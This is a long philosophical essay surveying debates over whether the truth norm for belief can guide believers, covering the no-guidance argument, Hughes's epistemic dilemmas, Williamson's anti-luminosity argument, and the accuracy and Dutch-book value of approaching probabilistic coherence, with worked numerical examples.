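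A rule can be useful even if it applies only after someone has reached a conclusion. Suppose the mother's rule were "When you reach a conclusion that flatters your family, think again". It would require her to do something she wasn't going to do. The truth norm doesn't help her even at that stage. If she reconsiders and again concludes that the girl is innocent, applying the norm doesn't change her belief. The complaint that the norm recommends nothing new also applies to the revision of beliefs, so it is more serious than the complaint that the norm comes too late.

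In his first reply, in 2010, Steglich-Petersen objected to a sentence in Glüer and Wikforss's original argument, which said that the truth norm in effect requires people to believe a claim if they already believe it. He argued that this confuses the condition in the norm with the state of mind a person needs in order to apply it. If the trader misreads the price and thinks expensive copper is cheap, "Buy low" doesn't require him to buy, though he will think it does. Similarly, if the girl did steal, the truth norm forbids the mother to believe she is innocent, whatever the mother thinks.

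He is right about that, but it doesn't help the mother, who can't see that she is breaking the norm. In their reply, *The Truth Norm and Guidance*, Glüer and Wikforss (2010) denied confusing the two things. They argued that the norm can't influence or motivate a belief, or give anyone a reason to form it. A norm could conflict with what someone believes and still be unable to do any of these.

Her sister, who accepts the footage, can use the norm to assess the mother's belief. Only a person still trying to answer the question gets no help from it.

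### Truth or pleasure

Steglich-Petersen answered the new version in *The No Guidance Argument* (2013). He imagines someone who accepts a different norm, on which she ought to believe a claim if and only if believing it would be pleasant. Suppose a claim is true but unpleasant to believe. If she follows the pleasure norm, she will ask how the belief would feel, find that it would be unpleasant, and not form it. If she follows the truth norm, she will ask whether the claim is true and come to believe it. The norm she follows affects what she ends up believing, and he thinks this is enough for the truth norm to guide her.

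He grants that the norm doesn't help anyone find out whether a particular claim is true, and that it makes no difference to a person who has already settled that. He thinks its role is to settle the earlier question of what sort of consideration bears on whether to believe something. Some philosophers take seriously the idea that the benefits of a belief could be reasons for it, and the truth norm gives them an answer.

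Glüer and Wikforss replied in 2015 that this sense of guidance is broader than what people ordinarily mean by following a norm. They also said it was unclear how the truth norm could settle whether it or some rival is the right norm for belief. Their second point seems correct. A rule for driving on the left doesn't include a reason to prefer it to driving on the right. Likewise, a person choosing between truth and pleasure needs a separate argument for the truth norm.

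Steglich-Petersen's sense of guidance may be too wide. Someone who follows the rule "Do whatever you decide to do" will often act differently from someone who follows "Do whatever your sister says", so by his test the first rule can guide people. Yet it is as useless as the oracle. He could answer that the truth norm at least points people towards a particular question, whether the claim is true. That is a real difference, but it helps only people who might otherwise have asked something else.

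It isn't clear that anyone decides what to believe without already considering what is true. Shah and Velleman observed that anyone who asks whether to believe a claim finds herself asking whether it is true. Steglich-Petersen himself says that people can hardly help taking this for granted, and he doubts that anyone could form a belief directly because it was pleasant. If so, the truth norm might correct a philosopher's theory of belief, but it wouldn't change how ordinary believers reason.

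Perhaps ordinary believers ask about truth because they already accept the norm, as Shah and Velleman think. The norm would then guide them all the time without their noticing. But Sullivan-Bissett and Noordhof (2019), in *The transparent failure of norms*, argue that the most plausible version of the norm can't explain why people ask about truth when deciding what to believe. If the norm permits people to believe truths but doesn't require it, for example, someone who had settled that a claim was true would still have to decide whether to use that permission, and nobody experiences this further decision.

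### Beliefs that nobody infers from a norm

Xintong Wei thinks that both sides have the wrong idea of guidance. She reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

1. A genuine norm must be able to guide people.
2. A norm guides a belief only if the believer infers the belief in accordance with her understanding of the norm, and this inference both motivates and justifies the belief.
3. Nobody can infer a belief from the truth norm in a way that does both.
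4. So the truth norm can't guide belief, and it isn't a genuine norm.

Steglich-Petersen's replies target step 3, and Wei agrees that they raise serious doubts about it. A defender can say, for example, that the trader's reason for buying is the low price itself, and that his belief about the price only enables him to respond to it. Likewise, the mother's reason to believe that her daughter stole would be the fact that her daughter did, not the mother's belief that she did, so the inference needn't be circular.

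Wei herself objects to step 2, which Steglich-Petersen's defence leaves in place. She cites psychological experiments, including Daniel Gilbert's, in support of Mandelbaum's view that belief comes first and any evaluation later. Someone who sees a car speeding towards her believes that it is coming and jumps out of the way without first consulting a norm. If all beliefs form like this, then on the inference model norms can't guide the formation of any belief, and if most do, norms can guide the formation of only a few.

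This objection would also rule out "Follow the evidence" as a guide to automatic beliefs, so it is a reason to doubt the inference model. But it doesn't show that the truth norm can guide belief in the cases Glüer and Wikforss had in mind. Sometimes a person does stop to ask what to believe, as a juror does, and the truth norm doesn't help the juror answer.

Paul Boghossian pointed out a second weakness in the inference model, using a rule about email. Suppose your rule is to answer at once any message that calls for an answer. To follow it, you infer from "This message calls for an answer" that you should answer now. But if making an inference is itself a matter of following a rule, you also need a rule for moving from "Do this when that condition holds" and "The condition holds" to "Do this". Following that rule requires another inference, and so on without end. People must therefore be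 able to follow some rules without inferring anything from them.

### Responding to reasons

Wei proposes that a norm guides a belief when the believer responds to the reasons that the norm picks out. Suppose a norm makes the cup's looking red a reason to believe that it is red. It guides your belief if three things hold:

- You are in a position to know that the cup looks red. In general, a person can be in a position to know a reason through perception, memory, testimony or reasoning.
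- You believe that the cup is red in response to that reason.
- In believing this, you show a disposition to have the belief while the reason holds and to revise it when the reason no longer holds, as when someone tells you that the lighting is red.

Under the truth norm, the reason to believe a claim is that it is true. A believer can be guided by the norm without making inferences from it, so automatic beliefs can count as guided.

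On this model, following a norm still differs from conforming to it by luck. Wei describes Lena, a writer who would believe that her first novel was an enormous success however badly it had done. If the novel happens to be a success, her belief is true, but the truth norm didn't guide it. The same goes for the mother if the thief was a lookalike. Hughes's unproved theorem raises no problem, since he isn't in a position to know that it is true and so has no available reason to respond to. Wei also suggests that a truth too complicated for ordinary people to believe is no reason for them to believe it.

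However, a reliable mechanism can pass this test without following a norm. A smoke alarm sounds when there is smoke and stops when the smoke clears. Likewise, part of the visual system might make someone believe that there is an edge in front of her whenever there is one, and drop the belief when there isn't. Wei says that the believer must use the fact *as a reason*, but she treats this as a basic notion and doesn't require the believer to understand the reason or have any beliefs about it. Her account therefore leaves most of the difference between a guided believer and a good detector unexplained.

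The model needs at least two additions. First, the belief should respond to reasons for distrusting its source. A person who learns that her friend is a liar can discount what he told her, whereas a smoke alarm can't discount smoke from burnt toast. Wei's example of the cup suggests that she would accept this. Second, the norm itself must help explain why the person responds as she does. McHugh and Whiting suggest, along these lines, that a norm guides people when having accepted or internalised it causes them, in the right way, to form beliefs that accord with it. Children whose parents correct them for believing without looking would meet this condition.

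Wei thinks people learn to treat truth as a reason through dealing with others, but she says her account works equally well if the disposition is innate. If it is innate, it is hard to see what the *norm* contributes. A person would be responding to facts about the world, and we could describe everything she did without mentioning a norm. With both additions the model is more plausible, but it no longer supports Wei's claim that epistemic norms can guide every belief. An infant's first beliefs, for instance, would probably not count as guided by a norm.

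It is also unclear whether the truth norm does any guiding on this model. Suppose a second mother trusts the footage. If it shows her daughter, Wei can say that the mother is responding to the fact that her daughter stole. If it shows a lookalike, there is no such fact, so the truth norm isn't guiding the mother, although she reasons in the same way. Wei can accept this, because she thinks that guidance depends partly on facts outside the believer's mind. But the footage changes the mother's mind in both cases, and the evidence norm accounts for both.

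### Standards that need not guide

Other philosophers accept that the truth norm doesn't guide anyone in the way Glüer and Wikforss describe, and deny that this matters. Pascal Engel is the best known of them. Pereira (2025), in *O problema da ausência de orientação da norma da verdade em crenças*, a study in Portuguese, finds three unsupported assumptions that Engel attributes to their argument:

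- A norm that helps define what belief is must also be an instruction about what to do.
- We can tell from the wording of a norm whether it could regulate anyone's thinking.
- Norms, or judgements about them, necessarily motivate people.

Engel distinguishes a norm from its wording and from its effect on a person's mind. On his view, it is unsurprising that "Believe only what is true" contains no directions for applying it, and its wording can't show that it has no influence. Pereira thinks this point and the one about motivation succeed, but he finds the remaining reply inconclusive. Glüer and Wikforss still need to argue that norms must be instructions, and Engel still needs to argue that the truth norm defines belief without being an instruction.

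The point about motivation is weaker than Pereira allows, because the no-guidance argument doesn't depend on people who accept a norm without being moved by it. The mother who resolves to believe only the truth is fully motivated, but she still can't use the norm to decide what to believe about her daughter. Engel's distinction between a norm and its effect on the mind is more useful, although, as Pereira notes, Engel then has to explain how the truth norm affects people.

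According to *Commitment, norm-governedness and guidance* (Kazemi, 2021), several philosophers have complained that the argument considers only whether norms guide people as they *form* their states of mind. They suggest that a state can be subject to a norm simply because we can assess it by that norm, whether or not anyone complies. Kazemi accepts the complaint but not the suggestion, and prefers to treat beliefs and similar states as commitments, which a person can discharge only by complying with certain norms.

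Someone who borrows money has to repay it, even if no rule about repayment influenced her decision to borrow. Similarly, the mother may be committed to the truth of what she believes however she came to believe it, and would have to revise the belief if it turned out to be false. This explains why the fault is hers. Mere assessment doesn't, since we can also assess a slow clock, but nobody would say it had broken a commitment. However, a borrower can check what she owes, whereas the mother can find out that she has broken her commitment only by finding out whether her daughter stole, which again requires evidence.

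In *Truth and Normativity*, Engel later acknowledged that norms by themselves seem unable to motivate or guide us, and answered that the norm of belief is knowledge. This change could help with guidance, though perhaps only because knowledge requires good grounds. A gambler who is sure his horse will win can ask whether he *knows* it will, realise that he doesn't, and become less sure. He can therefore use "Believe only what you know" to challenge a conclusion he has already reached, but he can't use "Believe only what is true" in this way.

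### Why evidence is different

The oldest suggestion is that the truth norm guides people indirectly, through a norm of evidence. McHugh and Whiting attribute it to Boghossian and Ralph Wedgwood. If people ought to believe only truths, and evidence is their best sign of what is true, they ought to go by the evidence, which is a norm they can follow. Similarly, a hospital's treatment guidelines exist because they help patients recover, but a nurse can follow them without knowing in advance who will recover.

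According to PhilArchive's summary of Teemu Toppinen's *How Norms (Might) Guide Belief*, Glüer and Wikforss think that this move fails too, because norms of rationality are no better at guiding belief than truth norms. But their reasons are different. The trouble with the truth norm was that its condition is the very thing the person is wondering about. The condition of an evidence norm is distinct from the belief. The mother can settle that the footage shows a girl with her daughter's face and coat putting things into a bag, and that this strongly supports theft, before she settles whether her daughter is a thief. So she can apply the norm before she has made up her mind, and it can recommend a belief that she doesn't have.

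Glüer and Wikforss, in *Reasons for Belief and Normativity*, object that following a norm of evidence demands too much. To apply it, a person needs beliefs about how her other beliefs support one another, and small children have no such beliefs, though many of their beliefs are surely justified. They also think the norm is unnecessary. If you believe there is beer in the fridge because you looked, your having looked explains your belief and makes it rational, and it is hard to see what following a rule would add.

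They also argue that not every belief can come from following a rule, an argument Swindlehurst distinguishes from the one about guidance. Suppose the mother applies the evidence norm to the footage. To do so, she needs a belief about whether the footage supports theft. If she can form that belief only by applying the norm again, she needs another belief about what supports it, and so on without end.

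These are good objections to the claim that norms have to guide every belief, but they don't show that a norm of evidence can't guide anyone. Some beliefs can rest directly on what a person sees or remembers, and she can still apply the norm when she stops to think. Most people who look in the fridge need no rule, but the mother might, because she is inclined to discount what the footage shows. It would at least give her a reason to distrust her own reaction.

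So one part of the original argument survives every reply. Nobody can settle a question by first checking whether the answer is true and then applying the truth norm, because checking already settles it. This shows that the truth norm isn't genuine only if every genuine norm must be usable in this way by the person it applies to. Truth may still explain why people should follow evidence. The same problem arises for a norm of following evidence only when someone's belief is about the very evidence she would use to settle the question.

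When the mother tells her sister "I know I ought to think she did it, but I don't", her remark makes sense if she means that the evidence is against her daughter. She has applied a norm that calls for a belief she lacks, and she can try to do something about that. The corresponding remark about truth would be "It's true that she did it, but I don't believe it", which nobody could sincerely say while trying to make up her mind.

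## Whether norms must be usable by those they bind

The no-guidance argument counts against the truth norm only if people must be able to use any norm that binds them. Epistemologists rely on this assumption in many other disputes. For example, it is a natural reason to reject the laws of probability as norms for credences, since no human can fully obey them. In *Epistemology Without Guidance*, Hughes argues that the assumption can't settle any of these disputes, at least when they concern very general norms such as "Believe only truths" and "Be rational".

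### The stolen copy

In his test case, a gang plans to steal a painting by Pieter Brueghel the Younger from a church in northern Italy. The police hear of the plan, move the painting to a vault, hang an identical copy in its place and hide a camera. The thieves take the copy home and celebrate. Under the truth norm, they ought not to believe that they have a Brueghel, because they don't have one. But given everything they have seen, it would be irrational of them not to believe it.

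A common reason for dropping the truth norm is that it can't guide people like the thieves. Bradley (2025), in *Contextualism and the truth norm*, illustrates this objection with Bernard, whose glass contains petrol although he has good reason to think it contains gin. The truth norm requires him to believe that it contains petrol, but he has no access to that fact. If a genuine norm can always guide the people it binds, the truth norm isn't genuine. The rationality norm is supposed to do better, because Bernard can follow his evidence.

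Hughes counts John Gibbons among the epistemologists who appeal to guidance in this way, and Gibbons does defend the rationality norm. But he also describes a problem with giving up the truth norm. If truth is only an optional extra, it is hard to say what is wrong with thinking "I believe it's raining, but it isn't."

Hughes keeps both norms. On his view, the thieves ought to believe that they have a Brueghel and also ought not to believe it. Neither requirement overrides the other, so they violate one whatever they do. He calls this view dilemmism, after moral dilemmas such as Jean-Paul Sartre's case of a student who must either leave home to fight fascism or stay with the mother who depends on him. In *Epistemic Dilemmas*, Hughes treats such cases as a test between two outlooks. On the first, people can always find out what norms require, use them as guides and comply with them, while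 on the second they sometimes can't. The two outlooks agree about most beliefs, but only the second allows dilemmas.

An instruction both to believe something and not to believe it seems about as useless as guidance can be. So if the demand that norms give guidance can't rule out dilemmism, which allows such instructions, it probably can't rule out much else.

### A perfect guide

Levitical law forbids eating pork. If someone orders salmon, the law guides her only if she chooses it at least partly because the law requires her to avoid pork. Hughes bases the strictest version of the demand that norms be usable on this idea. A theory is a perfect guide if, whenever it requires you to do something, you are able to do it for the reason that the theory requires it.

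A theory must meet two conditions to be a perfect guide. One is that whenever it requires something of you, you are in a position to know that it does. Hughes supports this with a story about a party, where he opened a bedroom door, saw what looked like a panther on the bed and slammed the door. The panther was a stuffed toy. If a real panther had also been hiding under the bed, his belief that there was a panther in the room would have been true, but the real panther still wouldn't have been his reason for slamming the door, because he didn't know about it. Following John Hyman, Hughes thinks that a fact can be your reason for doing something only if you know it. So a requirement can be your reason only if you know that you are under it.

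The other condition is that you can do what the theory requires. Dilemmism meets neither condition. The thieves can't know that the truth norm forbids their belief, and nobody can both have a belief and not have it.

### A woman who warms up slowly

No other theory meets the condition about knowledge either, if an argument Timothy Williamson published in 2000 is right. *Normativity Without Cartesian Privilege* (Srinivasan 2015) restates the argument and applies it to norms. The argument concerns feelings, which people seem to know about better than anything else. Suppose a woman wakes at six feeling freezing, warms up very gradually, and feels hot by noon. She pays attention to how she feels all morning.

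1. Assume that whenever she feels cold, she is in a position to know that she does, and that because she is paying attention, she does know it.
2. From one second to the next she warms up too little to notice, so her confidence that she feels cold hardly changes. If she stopped feeling cold within a second, she would then be wrong, and her belief a second earlier would have been right only by luck. Knowledge can't depend on that kind of luck. So if she knows at one moment that she feels cold, she still feels cold a second later.
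3. She feels cold at six. She therefore knows that she does, and so she feels cold one second after six.
4. The same reasoning applies to each of the 21,600 seconds until noon, so she feels cold at noon.
5. But at noon she feels hot.

Williamson rejects the first assumption. At some point in the morning the woman feels cold but isn't in a position to know it, however carefully she pays attention.

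Norms that tie belief to evidence can also apply when the believer can't know that they do. An open-minded parent might watch footage that starts as a blur and sharpens a little with every frame. She accepts that she ought to believe her child stole once the footage supports it well enough. At the first frame where it does, the norm requires her to believe that her child stole, but she can't know that it requires this because she can't distinguish that frame from the one before.

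Srinivasan concludes that there is no norm whose requirements a competent person can always recognise, even if she knows the norm itself. Many philosophers tie norms to the believer's own mind because people can't always tell whether a belief is true or reliably formed. But people can't always tell whether their evidence supports a belief either, so the same objection applies to these philosophers' own norms. Srinivasan also argues that if people can't always recognise what a norm requires, they can know it, try to follow it and still break it blamelessly. For example, Fred knows that he ought to give to the more effective of two charities. He researches them thoroughly, but his evidence is misleading and he gives to the wrong one, so he breaks the norm without being to blame.

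Many philosophers suspect that Williamson's argument has a hidden flaw. Some reply that certain states may partly consist in believing that one is in them, which would rule out the error in step 2. If feeling cold were such a state, the woman couldn't be wrong about it. This reply might work for feelings, but not for evidence, because thinking that the footage is clear enough doesn't make it so.

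Hughes argues that once we admit that norms can't always guide people, the demand for guidance no longer supports the condition that people must be able to comply with the norms that bind them. Someone who has never heard of Levitical law is able to avoid pork, but the law doesn't guide her. If ignorance already prevents norms from guiding people in some cases, requiring that people be able to comply won't make norms guide them in every case. There may still be other grounds for thinking that "ought" implies "can", such as fairness.

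### Counting failures

This is a little hasty, because Williamson's argument shows only that norms sometimes fail to guide people near the borderline, and a norm that sometimes fails may still be better than one that usually fails. Stewart Cohen and Juan Comesaña object to a view like Hughes's partly on these grounds, saying that people would face dilemmas several times an hour if it were right.

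Hughes replies that the rationality norm fails just as routinely. People tend to accept evidence for what they already believe and to judge an event more predictable once they know it happened. Such biases make beliefs irrational, and people usually can't detect them by introspection. People also have billions of beliefs, even on a conservative estimate, and thousands change every second as they walk down the street. So the rationality norm must very often require changes that people don't know they should make.

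Suppose that a man forms 1,000 beliefs on a walk. Thirty are false although his evidence supports them, and another twenty are true but come from biases he can't detect. If nothing else goes wrong, the truth norm fails to guide him 30 times and the rationality norm fails to guide him 20 times. On Hughes's view both norms apply, so there are 50 failures. Hughes doubts that a difference like this could decide between theories, and thinks the real figures would be very hard to establish.

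Hughes has a further argument about norms that, like the rationality norm, apply to every possible believer. He imagines Blixa, who has every kind of bias and can't detect any of them by introspection. The rationality norm applies to Blixa but rarely guides him, and there could be infinitely many people like him, so Hughes doubts that it makes sense to ask which norm guides believers more often.

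That seems right if a norm has to suit every possible mind. But people who care about guidance often want norms for human beings, and it is no objection to such a norm that some possible creature couldn't use it. Hughes himself allows that guidance may matter in choosing norms that hold only in particular circumstances, such as "Trust your doctor".

Bradley replies differently. Like Carr, he thinks that the meaning of "ought" varies with context, and he concludes that in one sense people ought to believe truths and in another they ought to be rational. He adds that we can judge rationality with or without allowances for a person's limits. Someone with a bias towards her existing beliefs may be unable to respond ideally to new evidence, but she does better if she moves in the right direction than if she ignores it. If the mother's credence in her daughter's guilt rose from 0.02 to 0.1, it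 would be well short of the 0.79 that conditionalisation requires, but she would still have responded to the footage.

Bradley claims that some norm of this kind can always guide a believer. To refute him, we would have to describe someone who could respond to evidence only in irrational ways, for example by becoming more confident that there are black swans whenever she saw a white one. He doubts that we would credit such a person with beliefs. This is plausible for someone who responds irrationally on every subject, but less so for the mother, whose inability to respond to the evidence may be limited to one. "Always" is also too strong, since there will be borderline cases of whether someone has moved as far as she can.

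### Looser kinds of guidance

The definition of a perfect guide may be too strict. Perhaps a norm guides you if you form a belief because you think the norm allows it, even if you are mistaken. On this view, the truth norm guides the thieves, because they think it allows them to believe that they have a Brueghel and they wouldn't have believed it otherwise. The rationality norm guides them too, so the objection to dilemmism no longer applies.

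Being guided by a norm might instead mean being disposed to comply with it, much as on Wei's account. The thieves have this disposition, since in normal circumstances they would believe they had a Brueghel only if they had one. If guidance also requires the disposition to succeed, the truth norm doesn't guide them, but then every norm will often fail to guide people, as before.

Some philosophers think that reasons, rather than norms, should guide people. They hold that only facts you know can be reasons for you, and that you can always do what you ought to do without being both irrational and lucky. This counts against the truth norm, because the thieves could avoid their false belief only by disregarding their evidence and happening to be right.

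Hughes replies with an example of two women in different rooms. One sees a red table. The other sees a white table that a hidden lamp makes look red. The first knows that there is a red table in front of her, while the second knows only that there seems to be one. Since appearances can mislead, the second woman sometimes has a weaker reason to believe that her table is red. In some such cases her reason won't be enough, so she ought not to believe it. But she could avoid believing it only by being irrational and getting lucky, which is the problem these philosophers wanted to avoid. They could answer that how things look is usually reason enough, so the problem will be rare. Even rare cases would show that they can't guarantee avoiding it.

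Daniel Greco and Susanna Rinard object that impossible requirements can't even serve as ideals. An ordinary runner can train with Eliud Kipchoge's marathon record in mind, but nobody can work towards running faster than herself. Hughes grants that nobody can make progress towards both believing and not believing the same thing, but replies that people can still try to meet as many requirements as possible and can avoid many conflicts by choosing better sources.

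Hughes thinks that strict accounts of guidance rule out every theory and loose accounts rule out none. If those are the only options, guidance can't help anyone choose between theories.

### Guidance that works at least once

Fox (2019), in *Revisiting the Argument from Action Guidance*, proposes another requirement, which is loose about how often a theory must guide people but strict about what counts as guidance. His example is Jill, a doctor with two pills. Her evidence strongly suggests that pill A will cure her patient and pill B will kill him, but the reverse is true. Objectivists, who think that what people ought to do depends on all the facts, say that she ought to prescribe B. Perspectivists, who think it depends on the information available to them, say that she ought to prescribe A.

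Fox doesn't require that a theory guide Jill in this case. He requires only that someone, at some time, could follow a theory correctly. This involves believing, for the reason the theory itself gives, that some consideration requires the action. A man who repays a debt because he thinks God commands people to keep promises isn't following Kant, even if Kant's theory also requires him to repay it. Fox then argues that objectivism fails even this modest test:

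1. If what people ought to do depends on all the facts, so does what they ought to believe. They may therefore believe a claim if and only if it is true.
2. No amount of evidence can then make it permissible to believe something false. Evidence makes no difference to what people may believe, so the only reason to believe a claim is that it is true.
3. Nobody believes a moral claim for that reason. One person may find it self-evident that killing for fun is wrong, and another may find it self-evident that it isn't. The second can't believe this because it is true, and since the two beliefs arise in the same way, the first person's belief doesn't rest on its truth either.
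4. So nobody ever believes for the right reason that a theory requires something, and no theory ever correctly guides anyone.

Fox finds this absurd and rejects objectivism. He argues that perspectivists avoid the problem because they can count evidence as a reason, and people do believe things because of evidence.

The weak point in Fox's argument is the second step. Smoke is a reason to leave a building because it is a sign of fire, although only the fire makes the building dangerous. Someone who accepts the truth norm can say that evidence is a reason in the same way. Fox would reply that a reason must help to make a belief permissible, and that evidence can at most excuse a false one. But this is a narrow use of the word "reason". Even if Fox is right, his argument applies most clearly to people who think that truth alone settles what one ought to believe. Hughes also accepts the rationality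 norm, and evidence affects whether a belief complies with that norm. Fox's argument therefore doesn't refute dilemmism, but it shows that Hughes's two options aren't the only ones.

### What a theory of rationality is for

Eder would ask what the theory is for before trying to settle whether the thieves' belief breaks a norm. She considers the ordinary concept of rationality too inexact for epistemology, and she recommends replacing it with more exact concepts for particular purposes, a method Rudolf Carnap called explication. So a theory for guiding people and a theory for assessing their beliefs can both be good theories of rationality.

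On her view, the thieves don't face a dilemma. They ought to go by their evidence, and they did. They fell short of the ideal of believing only truths, but that ideal isn't a norm in her sense.

Hughes objects that an ideal can also be a requirement. Ideally a builder finishes on time and on budget, and he may also be required to. That is true, but the builder is presumably required to by his contract, and believers have no such contract. The example leaves open whether truth is a requirement, and Hughes claims only that considerations of guidance can't show that it isn't. He and Eder are partly answering different questions. He denies that guidance can show which norms bind people, whereas she asks which theory to use if one wants guidance.

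Her answer still depends on what guidance is. She accepts that a norm can guide someone towards a belief only if he can, in principle, form it, and considers four accounts of this "can":

- It is enough that his forming the belief is possible. But then a norm could guide someone who complied with it by sheer luck.
- He must be able to form the belief by thinking about the norm and deliberately following it. Few if any beliefs meet this condition, because people can't believe at will.
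- It is enough that he can try, or try his best. Eder finds this idea in Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that we may carry out a norm only roughly, or do something that at least moves us in the right direction.
- He must be able to form the belief because he has internalised the norm, as Pollock's cyclist has internalised the rules for keeping her balance. Eder adopts this account.

She can answer Williamson with the account based on internalised norms. Pollock required only that a person's automatic thinking respond to the relevant states, not that the person first judge whether she is in them. The woman who warms up slowly may take off her jumper at about the right time without knowing exactly when she stopped feeling cold. McAllister, in *Rescuing a Traditional Argument for Internalism*, similarly argues that as long as the relevant states are directly accessible to whatever forms people's beliefs,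 people could always form justified beliefs if they took enough care, even though they can't always know what justification requires.

It also separates the truth norm from the evidence norm, which Hughes thinks no account of guidance can do. Nothing in the thieves' minds responds to the fact that the painting is a copy, so the truth norm can't guide them away from their belief. But the mother already has in mind what she saw on the footage, and she would judge it correctly if it showed someone else's child. Eder follows Pollock in allowing that people often misapply norms they have internalised, provided they could in principle discover and correct their mistakes. The mother could do that with the evidence she has, perhaps with her sister's help, whereas the thieves would need new evidence. Hughes could still ask how much help "in principle" allows, since with enough of it even Blixa might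 learn to spot his biases.

Eder mainly objects that Spohn's account makes the demand for guidance trivial. Spohn accepts "Believe only truths and as many of them as possible" as a perfectly good norm, even if people had no method for finding truths. But almost anyone can try to move toward that goal. Eder says that by this standard even coma patients might count as trying their best to believe every truth of logic. The coma example is unfair, because someone in a coma can't try to do anything. But people who are awake can try their best to believe the truth about an unproved theorem, and trying gives them no idea whether to believe it.

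For Eder, a norm guides people only if at least one rule or method helps them satisfy it. If the method must help people satisfy the norm fully, this requirement is a strong objection to the truth norm, since nobody will ever believe all and only truths. But "Be consistent" then faces the same objection. A person who notices that two of her beliefs conflict can revise them, but she will never find every conflict. If partial help is enough, "Be consistent" can guide people, but so can the truth norm, because following the evidence usually leads people to more truths and fewer errors. Spohn's account is then much less trivial than Eder suggests, as long as there is some way to tell whether a person has come closer to an ideal she can't reach.

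## Approaching an ideal that cannot be reached

Spohn thinks people may try their best to satisfy a norm they will never fully meet. In doing so, they assume that getting closer to it is worth the trouble, which is not always true. A bridge that stops a metre short of the far bank is as useless as one that stops halfway. The laws of probability are a good test case, because nobody's credences obey them all, but some people's come much closer than others'.

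### Small steps towards coherence

Suppose a neighbour has heard about the theft second-hand. When she thinks about the footage, she has a credence of 0.7 that the girl stole. When she thinks about how nice the family is, she has a credence of 0.5 that the girl didn't. The two credences ought to add up to 1, but they add up to 1.2.

To tell whether a change would improve her credences, we need a measure of how good they are. Inaccuracy is the sum of the squared gaps between a person's credences and the truth, where a true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0. If the girl stole, the neighbour's inaccuracy is (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.5)² = 0.34. Lower scores are better. Someone certain of the truth would score 0, and someone certain of the opposite would score 2. The neighbour could keep her credences or change them in several ways:

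| Credence that the girl stole | Credence that she didn't | Inaccuracy if she stole | Inaccuracy if she didn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.325 | 0.725 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1.62 |

The neighbour doesn't know whether the girl stole, so she doesn't know which of the last two columns applies to her. But if she lowers both credences by 0.05, her score improves either way. If she lowers them by another 0.05, it improves again, and her credences now add up to 1. The first reduction helps even if she never makes the second.

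De Bona and Staffel (2017), in *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters*, showed that this holds much more generally. For suitable measures of inaccuracy, certain ways of becoming less incoherent always make a person's credences more accurate. One such way is to move straight towards the nearest coherent credences. In the neighbour's case, this can be shown on a graph with her credence that the girl stole on one axis and her credence that the girl didn't on the other. All the coherent pairs lie on the straight line joining (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the truth is at one end of that line. If the neighbour starts off the line and takes the shortest path towards it, she gets closer to every point on it, and so to the truth whether or not the girl stole.

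The last row of the table shows that it matters how the neighbour becomes coherent. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are coherent too, but if she adopts them and the girl is innocent, she will be far less accurate than before. Coherence alone also doesn't make credences accurate. The mother's credences of 0.02 and 0.98 add up to 1, yet if her daughter stole, their inaccuracy is about 1.92, compared with 0.34 for the neighbour's incoherent credences.

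Small steps towards coherence can also save money. A bookmaker could charge the neighbour 70p for a bet that pays £1 if the girl stole, and 50p for a bet that pays £1 if she didn't. Both prices seem fair to her, but she pays £1.20 and is certain to get back only £1. Philosophers call such a pair of bets a Dutch book. At credences of 0.65 and 0.45 she would lose only 10p, and at 0.6 and 0.4 she would lose nothing. According to Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Julia Staffel uses both benefits to explain why coherence matters to people who will never achieve it.

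### When the evidence points another way

Konek thinks this explanation needs some revision. In his main example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but his credence is 0.2 in heads and also 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. If he adopts them, his inaccuracy falls from 0.68 to 0.5 however the coin lands, but he gives up his correct credence in heads.

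He should raise his credence in tails to 0.8 instead. This isn't guaranteed to help, since he will score 1.28 if the coin lands heads. But he will score only 0.08 if it lands tails, so his expected inaccuracy is 0.2 × 1.28 + 0.8 × 0.08 = 0.32, which is much better than 0.5. The philosopher Jim Joyce uses the weather to illustrate the point. One can say that Churchill, in northern Manitoba, is warmer than Vostok in Antarctica in every season without recommending Churchill's climate.

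Adopting the nearest coherent credences can also lead Joshua to make worse choices. Suppose he can take a safe bet that pays $3 on heads and $4 on tails, or a risky one that loses $1 on heads and pays $6 on tails. Given the coin's actual chances, the risky bet is worth $4.60 on average and the safe one $3.80. If he goes by his credence of 0.2 in heads, he will choose the risky bet. If he raises it to 0.5 to become coherent, he will no longer be vulnerable to a Dutch book, but he will choose the safe bet.

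Staffel could accept all this. As Konek notes, she says that her theory evaluates people's credences and isn't meant as guidance on how to change them. Konek proposes keeping her strategy but measuring practical value by how well credences guide choices in general, rather than by how safe they are from Dutch books. He argues that if the measures of accuracy and practical value are similar enough, some way of approaching coherence will always improve both.

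In *Approximate Coherentism and Luck*, Babic points out a problem with evaluating people by how incoherent they are. Two people have incoherent credences about a coin's bias, and the first person's are less incoherent. They toss the coin once, and both update on the result in the same way. If it lands heads, the first person is still less incoherent than the second, but if it lands tails, she is more incoherent. Babic thinks that a coin toss shouldn't decide which of them is more rational.

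His example assumes that they update by Bayes' rule without rescaling their credences to add up to 1, since rescaling would remove the incoherence. He accepts that defenders of approximate coherence may need a different rule for updating, and nobody has settled what it should be. The objection counts mainly against using incoherence to rank people. The neighbour still has a reason to lower both her credences now, because doing so will make them more accurate whatever she learns tomorrow.

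### Correcting one mistake out of two

The neighbour changes both credences together. People usually find and correct their mistakes one at a time, and that can make things worse.

Suppose a doctor is wondering whether a patient has an infection. Given the symptoms, the odds should be 1:1, and a positive test should double them to 2:1. But the doctor underestimates how common the infection is and starts at 1:2. She also trusts the test too much and quadruples the odds, so her two mistakes cancel out and she still ends up at 2:1.

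If a colleague persuades her to start at 1:1, she will still quadruple the odds and end up at 4:1. If a colleague instead persuades her to double the odds, she will still start at 1:2 and end up at 1:1. Either way, she follows one more rule than before but reaches a worse conclusion.

Her mistakes cancel only when the test is positive, so it doesn't follow that she should leave them alone. A negative test should halve the odds, from 1:1 to 1:2. She starts at 1:2 and divides by four, which gives 1:8. Correcting just one mistake would give her 1:4 instead, which is closer to 1:2. She could also correct both a little at a time. If she started at 2:3 and tripled the odds after a positive test, she would still reach 2:1, and after a negative test she would reach 2:9, which is better than 1:8. But she can do this only if she knows about both mistakes, and people often notice only one.

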